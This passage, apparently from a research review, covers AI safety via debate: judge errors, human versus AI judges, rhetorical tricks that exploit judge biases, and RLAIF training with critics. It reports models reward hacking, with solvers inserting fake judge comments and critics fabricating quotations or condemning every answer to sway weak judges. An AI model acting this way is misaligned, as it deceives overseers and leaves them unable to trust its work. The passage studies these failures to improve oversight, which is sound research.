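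A judge's own checks can also go wrong. Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the solver's defence and work through an example. In some debates, the Qwen3.5-35B judge invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic error while working through it, and rejected a program that both debaters considered correct. With simpler instructions, the same judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

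Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. The discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge* also raises the possibility that a critic from the judge's own model family misses the same errors as the judge.

Even the reference verdicts can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make a judge accept 90 percent of wrong answers, compared with 30 percent when the judge saw only the answer. One task asked for every date in a range, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge agreed, and the test marked both programs wrong. Elasky and colleagues had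 models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models found at least one problem in 57 percent.

### Human and AI judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a clearer benefit from debate for human judges than for AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

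The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. Judging by the published percentages, 92 of them were in the main debate group, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that may be due to chance.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had guessed again. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could be chance in groups this small. But in another group, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after people read a debate and before they discussed it together. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit of around 10 points plausible.

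The AI judges in the table below received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% |
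| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 started with few errors, so it gained far fewer percentage points than the humans, but it eliminated a larger share of its errors.

Unlike the people, the models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debaters to benefit and that Gemma was too weak to evaluate their arguments. Gemma's final accuracy was close to chance, as if the debate had stopped it from using facts it had learned.

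To give the models a starting point more like the humans', the researchers instructed half of them to hold a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50 to 60 percent, about as much as the humans did, but Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These instructions imitate human belief poorly, because the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the mistaken belief may only have been following instructions.

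Judges in these debates could check little of what they read. They couldn't tell from close reading whether the United States had banned supersonic flights, for example, so they had to decide which account was more believable. Their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

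### Arguments that exploit a judge's habits

A debater can win by style when the judge goes by which side is more believable. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an appeal to the reader's first impressions. That side had the right answer in some debates and the wrong one in others.

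On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models and backfired with none. They also told the debaters which trick to use, so the experiment doesn't show that models would discover these tricks in training.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The average, 52 percent, is barely better than chance. Because there were only four stories, some of the difference may come from the stories themselves rather than the speaking order.

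Judges who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This second comparison is the study's closest measure of whether judges looked in the right place. Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing judges to the physical evidence would make them more accurate.

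Judges' random mistakes tend to average out over many debates, but a debater can reliably win by exploiting a consistent bias, such as a tendency to trust long answers. Voudouris and others (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, argue that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates and that juries with varied members might reduce this danger.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When they combined several people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debates to 65 percent after them. Juries of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were less reliable. In three-member juries that discussed the case, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a judge who alone held a wrong one. When the jurors were different models with different assigned personas, lone judges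 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Training against a weak judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and the model in training has many chances to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether a critic could protect the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model also wrote a critique of each solution, and its reward as a critic rose with the number of the judge's eight votes against the solution.

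In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the answer key. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each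 batch trained the solver.

The transcripts give some evidence about localization. Late in training, the critic often pointed to steps that the solver had really skipped or left unjustified, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. Even a real gap wasn't enough for the judge to reach a verdict, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right and might have to solve the problem to do so.

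Recognizing a wrong solution was also easier for the critic than convincing the judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues trained it with the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict. They also tried to make the judge's search easier without a critic by having the solver write short, numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

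The critic can itself exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), a critic learned during training to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more right answers. The solver's accuracy still kept rising and ended above that of a solver trained by consultancy, but the published comparison comes from one random seed.

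Accuracy can rise under such a bad judge because training compares attempts with one another. If the judge accepts 10 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, right answers still earn twice as much reward on average as wrong ones. But an overseer who used the same verdicts to choose which answers to keep would reject 90 percent of the right ones.

It is unclear how much the critic itself needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, report that adding an untrained critic was no better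 than using the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 questions and put less pressure on the judge than full training would, so a fixed critic may have been good enough there but might not be in longer training.

Arcadia Alignment's critics also could not reason in private. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. Arcadia Alignment notes that by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that has to search for the error in front of the judge may therefore lose the argument even if it finds the error.

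### How much weaker the judge can be

A judge nearly as good as the critic gains little from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, its macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3. The critic's own accuracy seems to have limited the debate score with both judges.

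Much weaker judges may need to hear a reply to the critic. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and got it to focus on the mathematics again. The solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. Adding a reply had brought no advantage with the normal judge.

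Replies also made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but the critics there were free to agree and had not been trained to win. A reply is probably most useful when the critic has a reason to report errors that don't exist.

The gap in ability between overseer and overseen can also become too wide for any method tried so far. Elasky and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Engels and others, who measured oversight in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and wargames. They expressed the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. For a given gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games their success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.
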